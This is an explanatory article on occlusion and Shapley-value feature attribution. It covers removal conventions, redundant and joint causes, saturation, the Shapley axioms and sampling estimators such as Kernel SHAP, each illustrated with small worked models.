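# Shapley-value and occlusion-based attribution for model predictions: what each assumes and when the results mislead

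## Models, inputs and what it means to remove an input

Attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model. They give each part of the input an attribution score for its share in the output. The parts might be patches of an image, words in a sentence or columns in a table. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) opens with the example of a simple classifier built on the Titanic's passenger records. The classifier gives one passenger a 67% chance of survival, compared with 32% for passengers in general. Her sex is the only feature that raises the figure. Travelling third class lowers it, and being an adult lowers it slightly.

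Attribution is one of several ways to explain a model's predictions, alongside counterfactuals, typical examples and simpler stand-in models. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) calls attribution for individual predictions "extremely popular". Two families of attribution methods work by removing parts of the input. Occlusion removes a part and measures how much the output changes. Shapley methods average such changes over many combinations of present and absent parts, so that the scores add up to the difference between the output and a reference output. Both need a rule for what it means for a part to be absent, and most models don't come with one.

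### Origins

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in *A value for n-person games* (1953), where he showed that three axioms uniquely determine what a game is worth to each player when players gain by cooperating. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes it as a central solution concept of cooperative game theory, with applications in economics and politics. Štrumbelj and colleagues tried a related approach to single predictions in 2009, and the 2010 paper tied it to Shapley's theory by treating the feature values as players and the change in the prediction as the gain to divide. Occlusion developed separately, in computer vision. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position, to find out whether the classifier was locating the object or relying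 on its surroundings. Shapley-based attribution became widely known through SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). A precursor, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), extended Štrumbelj's method, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, presented SHAP as a framework covering six earlier methods. Its best-known implementation, according to *midr* (2025), is the Python library shap.

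### One number out, many parts in

In attribution, a model is a function f that takes an input x, made of n parts, and returns one number. Most classifiers return several. For example, the network that Zeiler and Fergus studied takes a crop of 224 by 224 pixels in three colour planes, or 150,528 numbers, and ends in a softmax layer, which turns one raw score per class into probabilities that sum to 1. An explanation therefore requires picking a class first. This is usually the predicted class, but Štrumbelj and Kononenko note that any class can be used. With the Titanic data, one could also explain the model's probability for "did not survive".

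One can also choose whether to explain the class probability, the raw score that enters the softmax (the logit), or the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)). These scales can give quite different attribution scores. Suppose one word raises a probability from 0.50 to 0.51 and another raises it from 0.98 to 0.99. The two increases are equal on the probability scale, but on the log-odds scale the second is more than seventeen times as large, about 0.70 against 0.04. A logit can also rise while the probability of its class falls, if the logits of rival classes rise more.

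With a language model, the number is often the log-probability of a given text, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), each given everything before it. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 to the two tokens of an answer, the answer has log-probability log(0.1), or about −2.3. Logarithms also explain why the output in the Titanic example splits into a separate contribution from each feature, which few models' outputs do. The classifier is a Naive Bayes model, which multiplies together one factor per feature, so the logarithm of its output is a sum with one term per feature.

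The parts of an input also need defining. They are usually columns in a table, words or tokens in a text, and single pixels, square patches or "superpixels" (connected regions of similar pixels) in an image. For all of these, Lundberg and Lee describe an altered input by a string of ones and zeros, one digit per part, and a mapping that converts the string into an input the model can process. In LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to a complex model's outputs on altered copies of an input, a 1 leaves a superpixel unchanged and a 0 replaces it with an average of the neighbouring pixels. For text that LIME represents as word counts, a 0 sets that word's count to zero.

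The person explaining a prediction chooses how to group the raw numbers into features, and that choice affects the result. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) took one person from a US income dataset and changed only how age was represented, from an exact number to a bracket, keeping the same classifier and SHAP explainer. Age fell from first place among the features, with a weight of 0.99, to fifth, with 0.37. Merging White and Black individuals, or White and Asian individuals, into one category could bring the score for race close to zero, which matters if someone is using the scores to check a model for discrimination.

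*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) ran a more tightly controlled comparison. Putting ages into bins flipped the predicted class in only 0.8% to 5.8% of cases, yet SHAP scores changed materially in a large majority of cases. The study also measured how far each explainer's scores move when nothing has changed, which such experiments need because a shift smaller than that is not evidence of an effect. Comparisons of this kind are still hard to interpret, because replacing an exact age with a value that represents its bin changes the numbers the classifier receives. Part of the shift in scores may therefore come from the changed input rather than from describing the same input differently.

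### Making an input absent

A network with 150,528 input positions needs a number in every position to compute an output. Removing a patch from a photograph therefore means replacing its pixels with other values. Black, grey and white are ordinary pixel values, so filling the patch with one of them doesn't mark it as missing. Similarly, a zero in the age column of a table describes a newborn, not a person of unknown age. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) write in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* that removing a feature is harder than simply not giving the model access to it.

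One could train a separate model for every subset of the inputs. A 2009 method did this by dropping some columns, retraining the classifier on the rest, and classifying the same case again. With 20 columns, this requires 2²⁰ models, a little over a million. Even with unlimited computing, the predictions for incomplete inputs would come from models other than the one being explained, an objection that Covert and colleagues note.

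It is more common to keep a single model and fix a convention for treating parts of its input as absent. A coalition is any set S of parts that count as present. The value function, v(S), is the model's output under this convention when only the parts in S count as present. An input with n parts has 2ⁿ coalitions, including the empty and full ones, so a complete table of v has 2ⁿ rows.

The simplest convention uses a baseline, a single reference input r whose values replace those of the absent parts:

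v(S) = f(x on S, r elsewhere)

Suppose a loan model takes three inputs, which are age, income and debts. The applicant is 52, with an income of 30,000 and debts of 5,000. The baseline is age 40, an income of 45,000 and debts of 10,000. When only age is present, v is the model's output for a made-up person aged 52 with an income of 45,000 and debts of 10,000. When age and debts are present, only income comes from the baseline.

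The second convention replaces the single reference with a background distribution, a population of reference inputs, and averages the output over it:

v(S) = average over y of f(x on S, y elsewhere), with y drawn from the background distribution

If the background is a list of 100 past applicants, finding v for age alone takes 100 runs of the model. Each run combines the age of 52 with the income and debts of one past applicant, and v is the mean of the 100 outputs.

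Using the average applicant as the baseline takes less computation than averaging the model's outputs over all the background applicants. For a linear model the two methods give the same result, and Lundberg and Lee list linearity as the assumption that justifies the shortcut. For other models the results can differ greatly. Suppose a model outputs 1 for incomes above 40,000 and 0 for the rest, and half the background applicants earn 20,000 while half earn 80,000. The average income is 50,000, so the model outputs 1 for the average applicant, but its average output over the background is 0.5.

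Under either convention, v of the full coalition is f(x), because nothing has been replaced. With no inputs present, v is the output for the baseline, or the mean output over the background. Covert and colleagues require the first property of any proper removal rule, and also require that v(S) not depend on the original values of the absent parts. Blurring a region of an image breaks the second requirement. A mountain is still recognizable after considerable blurring, so the model still receives some of the information that was supposed to be removed. The definition with a background distribution also leaves open whether to draw y without regard to the present values or only from cases that match them. SHAP's original definition uses matching cases, because it takes the expected output given the present values, but the practical versions mostly draw y without regard to those values.

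Occlusion and Shapley methods use the model only to compute v. Two models with the same values of v therefore get the same scores, even if they work differently inside. Shapley's original theory likewise rests on an assumption, inherited from von Neumann and Morgenstern, that a table of what each coalition can achieve represents a game adequately.

### Three choices behind 26 methods

Covert and his co-authors identified 26 published explanation methods that work by removing inputs, and showed that each is specified by three choices. The first is how to remove part of the input: by setting it to zero or a baseline value, blurring it, averaging over one of various distributions, or using separately trained models. The second is which model behaviour to measure. Many methods measure the prediction, on whichever scale, but some measure the loss, or how far the prediction is from the true label,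 for one case or across a whole dataset. The third is how to summarize the results, because an input with n parts has 2ⁿ possible coalitions of parts, too many to read one by one. A summary may remove one part from the full input, add one part to the empty input, or average over coalitions as the Shapley value does. It may also omit scores and return a small set of parts that matter.

| Method | How it removes inputs | What it measures | How it summarises |
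|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | sets them to zero | prediction | removes one part or patch |
| PredDiff (prediction difference analysis) | averages over values likely given the present ones | prediction | removes one part or patch |
| Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method of 2010 | averages over all possible values, equally weighted | prediction | Shapley value |
| Kernel SHAP (a practical version of SHAP) | averages over a background distribution | prediction | Shapley value |
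| Permutation test | averages over a background distribution | loss across a dataset | removes one part |
| Meaningful Perturbations | blurs them | prediction | finds a small set whose removal lowers the output |

The entry for occlusion is slightly simplified. Zeiler and Fergus used a grey square, but their preprocessing subtracted the average training image, so the grey was probably near zero after preprocessing.

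Any option for one choice can be combined with any option for the others. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) built and compared more than 60 new methods this way. Separating the choices also helps explain why two methods disagree. Occlusion and Kernel SHAP differ both in how they remove inputs and in how they summarise the effects, so either difference could explain a disagreement between their scores. Occlusion and PredDiff differ only in how they remove inputs, so a disagreement between them is easier to trace.

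### Two small models

Two small models serve as examples. Each has two inputs, a and b, which take the value 1 or 0. EITHER outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and BOTH outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. The output to explain is the one for a = 1 and b = 1. The baseline is a = 0 and b = 0, so removing an input means setting it to 0.

| Coalition S | v(S) for EITHER | v(S) for BOTH |
|---|---|---|
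| neither input | 0 | 0 |
| a alone | 1 | 0 |
| b alone | 1 | 0 |
| a and b | 1 | 1 |

The first and last rows are the same for the two models because both output 0 when no inputs are present and 1 when all are. The models differ only in their output when a single input is present. Game theorists have long studied tables of this kind. In *Simple Games*, Shapley (1954) set out to classify the games in which every coalition either wins or is powerless, and listed all of those with up to four players. EITHER and BOTH are two of the two-player cases.

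The values of v change when a background distribution replaces the baseline of zeros. If all four combinations of a and b are equally likely, EITHER outputs 1 for three of them, so its v is 3/4 with no inputs present. It rises to 1 once either input is present. Štrumbelj and Kononenko use this case under the name "1 OR 1". For BOTH, v is 1/4 with no inputs present, 1/2 with one and 1 with two. The difference to be explained is v with both inputs present minus v with none. It was 1 for each model against the baseline of zeros, but against this background it is 1/4 for EITHER and 3/4 for BOTH.

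## Occlusion: the change when one part of the input is removed

Occlusion assumes that if a part of the input mattered to the output, removing it would change the output. *Regional Multi-scale Approach for Visually Pleasing Explanations of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats the change in the prediction as a causal effect and considers features with larger effects more important.

Covert and colleagues connect this reasoning to philosophy and psychology. In philosophy it is the method of difference, one of John Stuart Mill's five methods for inferring causes. If two cases differ in only one respect and the effect occurs in only one of them, that difference is the cause, or an indispensable part of the cause. Psychologists call this reasoning a subtractive counterfactual, as when a driver thinks "if I hadn't stopped for petrol, I would have missed the crash".

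Mill's method suits a trained model well because one can run the model twice on inputs that differ only in the removed part. The conclusion applies only to the model. Removing a passenger's sex from the Titanic data can show that the classifier's output depends on sex, but not that sex caused anyone to survive.

The removal score of part i is

removal score of i = v(all inputs) − v(all inputs except i)

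A positive score means the part raised the output, and a negative score means the part lowered it. For tables and text, this method is usually called leave-one-out. With a single baseline, an input with n parts takes n + 1 runs of the model, one on the original input and one with each part removed.

### Drawing the map

For an image of 224 × 224 pixels and patches of 16 × 16, occlusion first runs the network on the untouched image and records the score of the chosen class. It then fills the top-left patch with grey, runs the network again, and subtracts the new score from the original. It restores the patch and repeats this for every other patch, row by row. The image holds 14 × 14 = 196 patches, so this takes 197 runs, including the one on the untouched image. Colouring each patch by its score difference gives a heat map.

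Zeiler and Fergus plotted the probability of the correct class itself, so low values marked the regions that mattered. They also plotted the most probable label for each position of the square. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the label stayed "pomeranian" for most positions but became "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face and left the ball visible. This second map shows which class the model predicts instead, which a drop in probability can't show.

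Zeiler and Fergus's photograph of a car shows why it helps to measure the output rather than activity inside the network. The strongest feature in the network's fifth layer responded to the text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. They concluded that the model was locating objects rather than relying on the surroundings, although they showed maps for only three test images.

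### Patch size and overlap

The map depends on the size of the patch. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for explaining models that analyze tissue images, notes that large patches may remove several features at once, while small ones can amplify noise. A larger patch can also reveal the importance of features that can substitute for each other, which smaller patches miss. If a network can recognize a face from either eye, covering one eye may not change the score, while covering both may lower it sharply.

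Patches can also overlap if the stride, the distance the patch moves each time, is less than the patch's width. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026), for example, moves a 5 by 5 window one pixel at a time and gives each pixel the average score of all the windows that contain it.

Averaging makes the map smoother, but it also spreads credit to pixels that don't affect the output. Suppose only one pixel in a row affects the output, and removing it lowers the output by 1. With a window three pixels wide and a stride of one, every window that contains this pixel scores 1 and every other window scores 0. The pixel gets an average of 1. Its immediate neighbours get 2/3, because two of their three windows contain it, and the next pixels out get 1/3, so the map gives nonzero scores to five pixels when only one affects the output.

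Overlap also increases the amount of computation. For the 224 by 224 image and 16 by 16 patch, a stride of 8 gives 729 positions, and a stride of 1 gives 43,681. In *Beyond Occlusion* (2025), which studied a network that detects prostate cancer, occlusion took 1.06 seconds for one tile of a microscope slide and nearly 27 minutes for a whole slide. The study looked for faster methods that need only one pass through the network, and judged them partly by how well they agreed with the occlusion maps.

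The structure of the data can sometimes guide the choice of window and stride. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) applies occlusion to electrical waveforms, where a sliding window is a good fit because disturbances last for stretches of time. Its stride of one-eighth of a cycle, or 2.5 milliseconds, is shorter than the shortest type of event it considers. Photographs rarely have such a natural unit, so drawing the map at several patch sizes is worthwhile.

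### Prediction difference analysis

A network may respond to the grey square itself, so prediction difference analysis replaces the patch with plausible content. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko introduced the method in 2008 for single features, replacing each with values drawn independently of the other features. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues adapted it to images in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017) by removing whole patches and drawing replacement pixels to fit the surroundings.

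In their standard setting, a window of 10 by 10 pixels sits inside a larger one of 14 by 14. A statistical model of image patches, a multivariate normal distribution, generates ten versions of the inner window that fit the pixels around it. The classifier runs on all ten altered images, and the method averages the ten probabilities to get p(c | x without the window), where c is the class. The window's score is then

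log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | x without the window)

which is the fall in the log-odds of the class. Each pixel's final score is the average over all the windows that contain it.

Negative scores can be informative. For a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled "cockatoo", the bird's face supported the label while parts of its body counted against it. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that the classifier treated those parts as evidence for its second choice, "white wolf".

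When occlusion replaces a patch with plausible content, a pixel can score highly only if it affects the class and is hard to predict from its neighbours. If it is easy to predict, the replacement resembles the original and the output barely changes. Zintgraf and colleagues consider this an advantage, and their maps concentrated more on the object than maps made with patches copied from other photographs. But this kind of replacement can also hide pixels that the network uses. When Covert and colleagues approximated it on handwritten digits, removing single pixels had a negligible effect and produced a map full of noise. They attribute this to strong correlations between pixels.

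Larger windows help with this, up to a point. Zintgraf and colleagues were surprised that removing one pixel measurably affected AlexNet, an early image network, but the signs of the scores were hard to interpret at that scale. Very large windows made the map blurry. The method is also slow. At a stride of one, a 224 by 224 image has 46,225 windows of 10 by 10 pixels, so taking ten samples for each window requires 462,250 runs of the model. Analyzing one image took an average of 20 minutes for AlexNet, 30 for GoogLeNet and 70 for VGG, a deeper network.

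### Redundant causes and joint causes

More realistic replacements don't solve the main problem with removal scores, which appears even in the small models EITHER and BOTH. With a baseline of zeros, the difference to explain is 1 for each model.

| Model | Output with a and b | Output without a | Output without b | Removal scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EITHER | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
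| BOTH | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |

In EITHER, the inputs are redundant causes. Each input is enough to keep the output at 1, so removing the other changes nothing, and both get a score of zero. In BOTH, they are joint causes. Removing either one drops the output to 0, so the scores count the same difference twice. Removal scores need not add up to any particular total.

These results fit Mill's wording, which says that the method of difference can identify an indispensable part of a cause. Each input is indispensable in BOTH, though indispensability can't be divided into shares, and neither input is indispensable in EITHER.

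In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) use the BOTH table to prove that leave-one-out lacks completeness. They also prove that it keeps two other properties of the Shapley value: inputs that contribute equally to every coalition get equal scores, and an input that never changes the output in any coalition gets zero. However, a score of zero doesn't show that the model ignores an input, because another part of the input may have the same effect.

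Removal scores add up to the difference being explained when the effects of the inputs are additive, whatever the correlations in the data. Statistical independence between the inputs isn't enough. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes occlusion as an estimate of the Shapley value from a single coalition, and calls it unbiased when the features inside the patch are independent of those outside. But if all four combinations of a and b are equally likely in the background, the two inputs are independent and both removal scores for EITHER are 0, although the difference to explain is 1/4. For BOTH, the scores are 1/2 each, which again adds up to more than the difference of 3/4.

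Real inputs often repeat information. A company report may state the same figure in a paragraph and in a chart, and a model that reads page images can answer from either. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) points out that attribution benchmarks often mask one region and check whether the answer changes, a test that misses a fact's importance if a copy remains elsewhere.

It also examined a benchmark that masks each element of a page in turn, selects the one whose removal makes the answer least probable, and discards ambiguous cases. Among 145 annotated questions, the benchmark had kept 78 of the 115 whose fact had no copy (68%) but only 11 of the 30 whose fact had one (37%). Thirty questions is a small sample, but the lower rate for repeated facts makes sense. A benchmark that filters out repeated facts will make removal scores look more reliable than they are.

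### Saturation, and the choice between probability and logit

Removal scores can also be small when no input is fully redundant. Suppose a classifier's logit starts at −2 and two cues each add 4. A logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−logit)), turns the logit into a probability.

| Cues present | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | −2 | 0.119 |
| one | 2 | 0.881 |
| both | 6 | 0.998 |

Removing either cue lowers the probability from 0.998 to 0.881, a drop of 0.117. Removing both lowers it by 0.878, so the two single-removal scores add up to only about a quarter of the total drop. The sum falls short because the probability saturates near 1, which leaves little for the second cue to add. On the logit scale, removing either cue lowers the output by 4 and removing both lowers it by 8, so the scores add up exactly.

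Covert and colleagues suspected saturation in a model that predicts from 12 features whether a person earns more than $50,000. For one person whose explanations they plotted, the removal scores differed noticeably from both the Shapley values and the scores for adding one feature to an empty input. The problem may not be general, because across 256 people the Shapley values were about as close to the removal scores as to the scores for adding one feature.

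Using logits helps only when the flattening happens in the last step, where the logit is converted to a probability. If the logit starts at −2 and gains 8 whenever at least one cue is present, removing one of two cues changes neither the logit nor the probability. The redundancy is then inside the model, so changing the output scale won't reveal it.

Logits also leave out the competition between classes. Zintgraf and colleagues compared maps from before and after the softmax for a photograph of an elephant whose three most probable classes were all kinds of elephant. The maps for the three classes looked alike before the softmax, because similar features support all three, but differed after it, showing that the model used the ears to distinguish the classes.

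The choice of output therefore depends on the question. The logit suits asking what supports "elephant of this kind" at all, and the softmax output suits asking why this kind rather than another. The log-odds that Zintgraf and colleagues use account for rival classes without flattening near a probability of 1. If a decision depends on a fixed probability threshold, such as 0.9 for a loan, the probability itself is still useful. In the two-cue example, removing either cue would take the applicant below that threshold.

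### Checking scores and removing groups

Despite these problems, a removal score correctly measures how the output changes for one altered input, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running that input. In EITHER, the score of 0 for a correctly shows that removing only a leaves the output unchanged, but it doesn't measure a's share of the credit. A Shapley value is harder to check because it averages changes over many altered inputs, so no single run can confirm it.

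Occlusion can also remove several parts at once. Removing a and b together lowers the output of EITHER by 1, which reveals the dependence that was not visible in the separate scores. The scores for removing a, b and both are 0, 0 and 1 for EITHER, and 1, 1 and 1 for BOTH, so they distinguish the two models. In the saturation example, they are 0.117, 0.117 and 0.878 on the probability scale.

*One Fact, Many Places* applies the same remedy to documents. It first masks the region that a benchmark lists as the source of a fact, then masks every copy of that fact. It measures redundancy as the share of initially correct answers that stay correct after the first mask but not after the second. This works because annotators had already located the copies.

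Without such knowledge, someone has to search for the right groups. An image with 196 patches has 19,110 pairs and 1,235,780 triples, so testing every group soon becomes impractical as group size increases. Grouping neighbouring patches takes little computation, but it won't find two copies of a fact at opposite ends of a page. Larger groups also blank out more of the input, which takes the altered image further from the training data. A group's score doesn't determine how to divide the credit within it, so someone who needs one number per part needs another rule.

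### Comparisons with Shapley methods

Occlusion takes little compute with a coarse grid, but far more when the patch moves one pixel at a time. For comparison, *MorphoSHAP* (2026) tested Kernel SHAP on images with budgets of 32 to 4,096 sampled coalitions. If each coalition takes one run, the 197 runs for the grid of 196 patches fall near the bottom of that range, while moving the same patch one pixel at a time takes more than ten times the largest budget.

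The extra computation of Shapley methods gives a better explanation on some tests but not others. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight image networks, using the same 1,000 photographs for each. The methods included occlusion and GradientSHAP, which approximates Shapley values from gradients (the output's sensitivity to tiny changes in each pixel) instead of removing coalitions of patches.

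The Pointing Game measures the share of images in which the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box around the object. Max-Sensitivity measures how much the attribution map changes when the input changes slightly, so lower is better.

| Network | Pointing Game, occlusion | Pointing Game, GradientSHAP | Max-Sensitivity, occlusion | Max-Sensitivity, GradientSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.938 | 0.963 |
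| ViT-B/16 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.995 | 1.420 |
| Swin-B | 0.78 | 0.73 | 1.449 | 1.610 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.883 | 1.250 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.66 | 0.65 | 1.073 | 1.400 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 1.019 | 0.950 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.709 | 1.050 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.953 | 1.120 |

Occlusion did better on the Pointing Game for all eight networks and was more stable for seven of them. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network and the others are transformers or hybrids, so the advantage isn't limited to convolutional networks, for which Zeiler and Fergus devised the method.

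However, the result is weaker than it looks. The boxes are so large that a random point lands inside about 61% of the time, so 0.66 on MaxViT-S is barely better than chance. Nishankar and colleagues also used a stricter measure based on the object's exact outline, which lowered several perfect scores to between 0.5 and 0.6, but they didn't apply it to occlusion or GradientSHAP. They also discarded the signs of the attribution scores, so the highest-scoring pixel can come from a patch that counts against the class. More fundamentally, a network may rely on the background, and an accurate map would then peak outside the box and fail the Pointing Game.

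*TempShap* (2026) compares leave-one-out more directly with Shapley methods, on networks that forecast time series. When the experimenters planted duplicate information in the input, leave-one-out gave it only about half credit, because the network could still use the other copy after one was removed. When they lowered the planted correlation to 0.20, the two approaches gave indistinguishable results. This is good evidence that redundancy caused the gap, since the experimenters controlled the amount of redundancy.

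*TempShap* also tested how well each method ranks the parts of an input, by deleting them in order of their scores and measuring how much the forecast worsened. When it replaced deleted values with the mean, its Shapley ranking beat leave-one-out in all nine combinations of dataset and model. This advantage did not hold when the test instead filled the gaps with values inferred from the rest of the series, so which method ranked better for these forecasting networks depended on how the test replaced deleted values. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which selects passages for a language model, also finds leave-one-out less accurate than Shapley values, but reasonable on a small computing budget.

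## Shapley values: dividing the whole difference among the inputs

The removal scores for EITHER add up to 0 and those for BOTH add up to 2, although the difference to explain is 1 in each case. Shapley methods instead divide the total difference among the inputs. Suppose a model outputs 0.30 for a loan applicant and 0.75 for the baseline, and the two sets of inputs differ only in age, income and debts. Those three must together account for the whole fall of 0.45, with no part left out or counted twice. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) treats this requirement as part of the attribution problem. Cost-sharing has a similar requirement, since the people who use a service must together pay the whole bill.

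Changing the inputs one at a time always gives shares that add up to the whole difference. If we start from the baseline and switch age to the applicant's value, then income, then debts, the resulting changes in the output sum to −0.45. However, the shares depend on the order. In EITHER, whichever input comes first gets all the credit, and in BOTH the last one does. The Shapley value averages each input's share over all possible orders, since there is no reason to prefer one. Shapley proved that this is the only division that satisfies a short list of rules.

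### The four axioms

Write N for the set of all n inputs and φᵢ for the score of input i.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores add up to the whole difference. | φ₁ + … + φₙ = v(N) − v(∅) |
| Symmetry | Two inputs that add the same amount to every coalition get the same score. | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S without i and j, then φᵢ = φⱼ |
| Dummy | An input that never changes the output gets zero. | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ = 0 |
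| Additivity | If two value functions are added together, so are the scores. | φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w) |

Shapley's 1953 paper has three axioms because one of them combines completeness with the dummy rule.

The first three are easy to motivate. Additivity is easiest to see with a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. With a fixed baseline, additivity and the scaling that goes with it make an input's score for the forest the average of its scores for the trees.

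### The formula and a worked example

The Shapley value can be written as an average over orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) × sum over all orders of [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

Here P is the set of inputs that come before i in the order. Many orders share the same P, so one can also group them and sum over coalitions:

φᵢ = sum over all S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The weight is the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the inputs before i and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it.

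For example, the model f = 4a + 2bc outputs 6 when all three inputs are 1 and 0 at the baseline, where all three are 0. Changing a from 0 to 1 always adds 4, while changing b or c from 0 to 1 adds 2 only if the other is already 1.

| Order | Change from a | Change from b | Change from c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| a, c, b | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| b, a, c | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| b, c, a | 4 | 0 | 2 |
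| c, a, b | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley values are 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 6. The removal scores are 4, 2 and 2, which add up to 8 because they count the joint effect of b and c twice.

The coalition formula gives the same result. With three inputs, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the coalition of two. Input b adds nothing to the empty coalition or to a, but adds 2 to c and 2 to a and c together. Its score is therefore 2 × 1/6 + 2 × 1/3 = 1.

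The last of those terms is b's removal score. With n inputs, an input's removal score has a weight of 1/n in its Shapley value, as does the effect of adding the input to an empty coalition. For an image with 196 patches, the change that occlusion measures has a weight of only 1/196 in the average.

### Why the axioms leave one solution

The proof breaks v into simple blocks. Each block belongs to a set of inputs T and contributes a fixed amount when all of T is present, and nothing otherwise. The axioms determine how to divide a block's amount among the inputs. Inputs outside T never affect what the block contributes, so they get zero by the dummy axiom. The inputs in T are interchangeable, so they get equal shares by symmetry, and those shares add up to the block's amount by completeness.

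Once v(∅) is subtracted, any value function can be written as a sum of such blocks in exactly one way. The block for a single input is what it adds on its own. The block for a pair is what the two add together beyond their single blocks, and so on for larger sets. By additivity, each input's score is the sum of its shares, so the scores are uniquely determined. For f = 4a + 2bc, the formula directly gives a block of 4 for a alone and a block of 2 for b and c together, so a, b and c score 4, 1 and 1.

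Dropping any one axiom lets other rules in. Suppose the same model also receives a fourth input, d, that it ignores.

| Rule | a | b | c | d | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| Removal score | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | completeness |
| Changes in the fixed order a, b, c, d | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | symmetry |
| Equal shares for all inputs | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | dummy |
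| Equal shares for all inputs except dummies | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | additivity |

Lundberg and Lee claimed in 2017 that their other properties made symmetry redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi refute this with a product of three inputs, all equal to 1. Scoring the inputs in a fixed order gives 0, 0 and 1, which violates symmetry, yet this rule has all the properties that Lundberg and Lee listed. The mistake is in the proof of uniqueness and doesn't affect SHAP scores, which satisfy symmetry.

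### Different models with the same scores

EITHER and BOTH have the same Shapley values. In EITHER, a adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second. In BOTH, a adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second. The average over the two orders is 1/2 in each model, and the same is true for b. Each input also has a Shapley value of 1/2 in a model that outputs (a + b)/2.

| Model | Shapley values | Removal scores |
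|---|---|---|
| EITHER | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 and 0 |
| (a + b)/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| BOTH | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 1 |

Someone who sees only the Shapley scores of 1/2 can't tell whether changing one input would leave the output unchanged, halve it or bring it to zero. The removal scores do differ between these models.

Changing the reference doesn't solve the problem. If all four combinations of a and b are equally likely in the background, the scores differ between EITHER (1/8 for each input) and BOTH (3/8 for each). But EITHER then has the same scores as a model that outputs (a + b)/4. Some information is always lost, because the table of v has 2ⁿ rows and the explanation has only n scores. Interaction indices recover part of it by scoring joint effects separately.

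### Estimating the scores

An exact calculation needs v for every coalition, about 10⁵⁹ values for 196 patches, so for most networks one can only estimate the scores. Tree ensembles are an exception. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes TreeSHAP, an efficient algorithm that uses information stored in the trees during training and needs no sampling.

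The simplest estimator draws a random order of the inputs, starts from the baseline, switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and records each change in the model's output. It repeats this with new orders and averages the changes for each input. Each order takes n + 1 runs of the model and gives one observation per input. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2009 sampling method of this kind as useful when there are many inputs.

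The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders sampled. In 4a + 2bc, b adds 0 in half the orders and 2 in the other half, so its estimate has a standard error of 0.1 after 100 orders and 0.01 after 10,000. Together, b and c add exactly 2 in every order. If the estimate for b is 1.1, the estimate for c is therefore 0.9, and b appears to matter more although their true scores are equal. The scores add up to 6 even after a single order, so completeness is not evidence that the estimates are accurate.

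**Kernel SHAP** turns the problem into a regression. It looks for scores whose sum over the inputs in S comes as close as possible to v(S) − v(∅), across all coalitions at once. In other words, it minimizes

sum over S of w(S) × [v(S) − v(∅) − sum of φᵢ over i in S]²

with the weights

w(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)]

where s is the number of inputs in S and C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. For the empty and full coalitions the denominator is zero and the weight infinite, so the fit has to match those two exactly, which guarantees completeness. With ten inputs, a coalition of one has a weight of 0.1 and a coalition of five about 0.0014. Coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full count for more.

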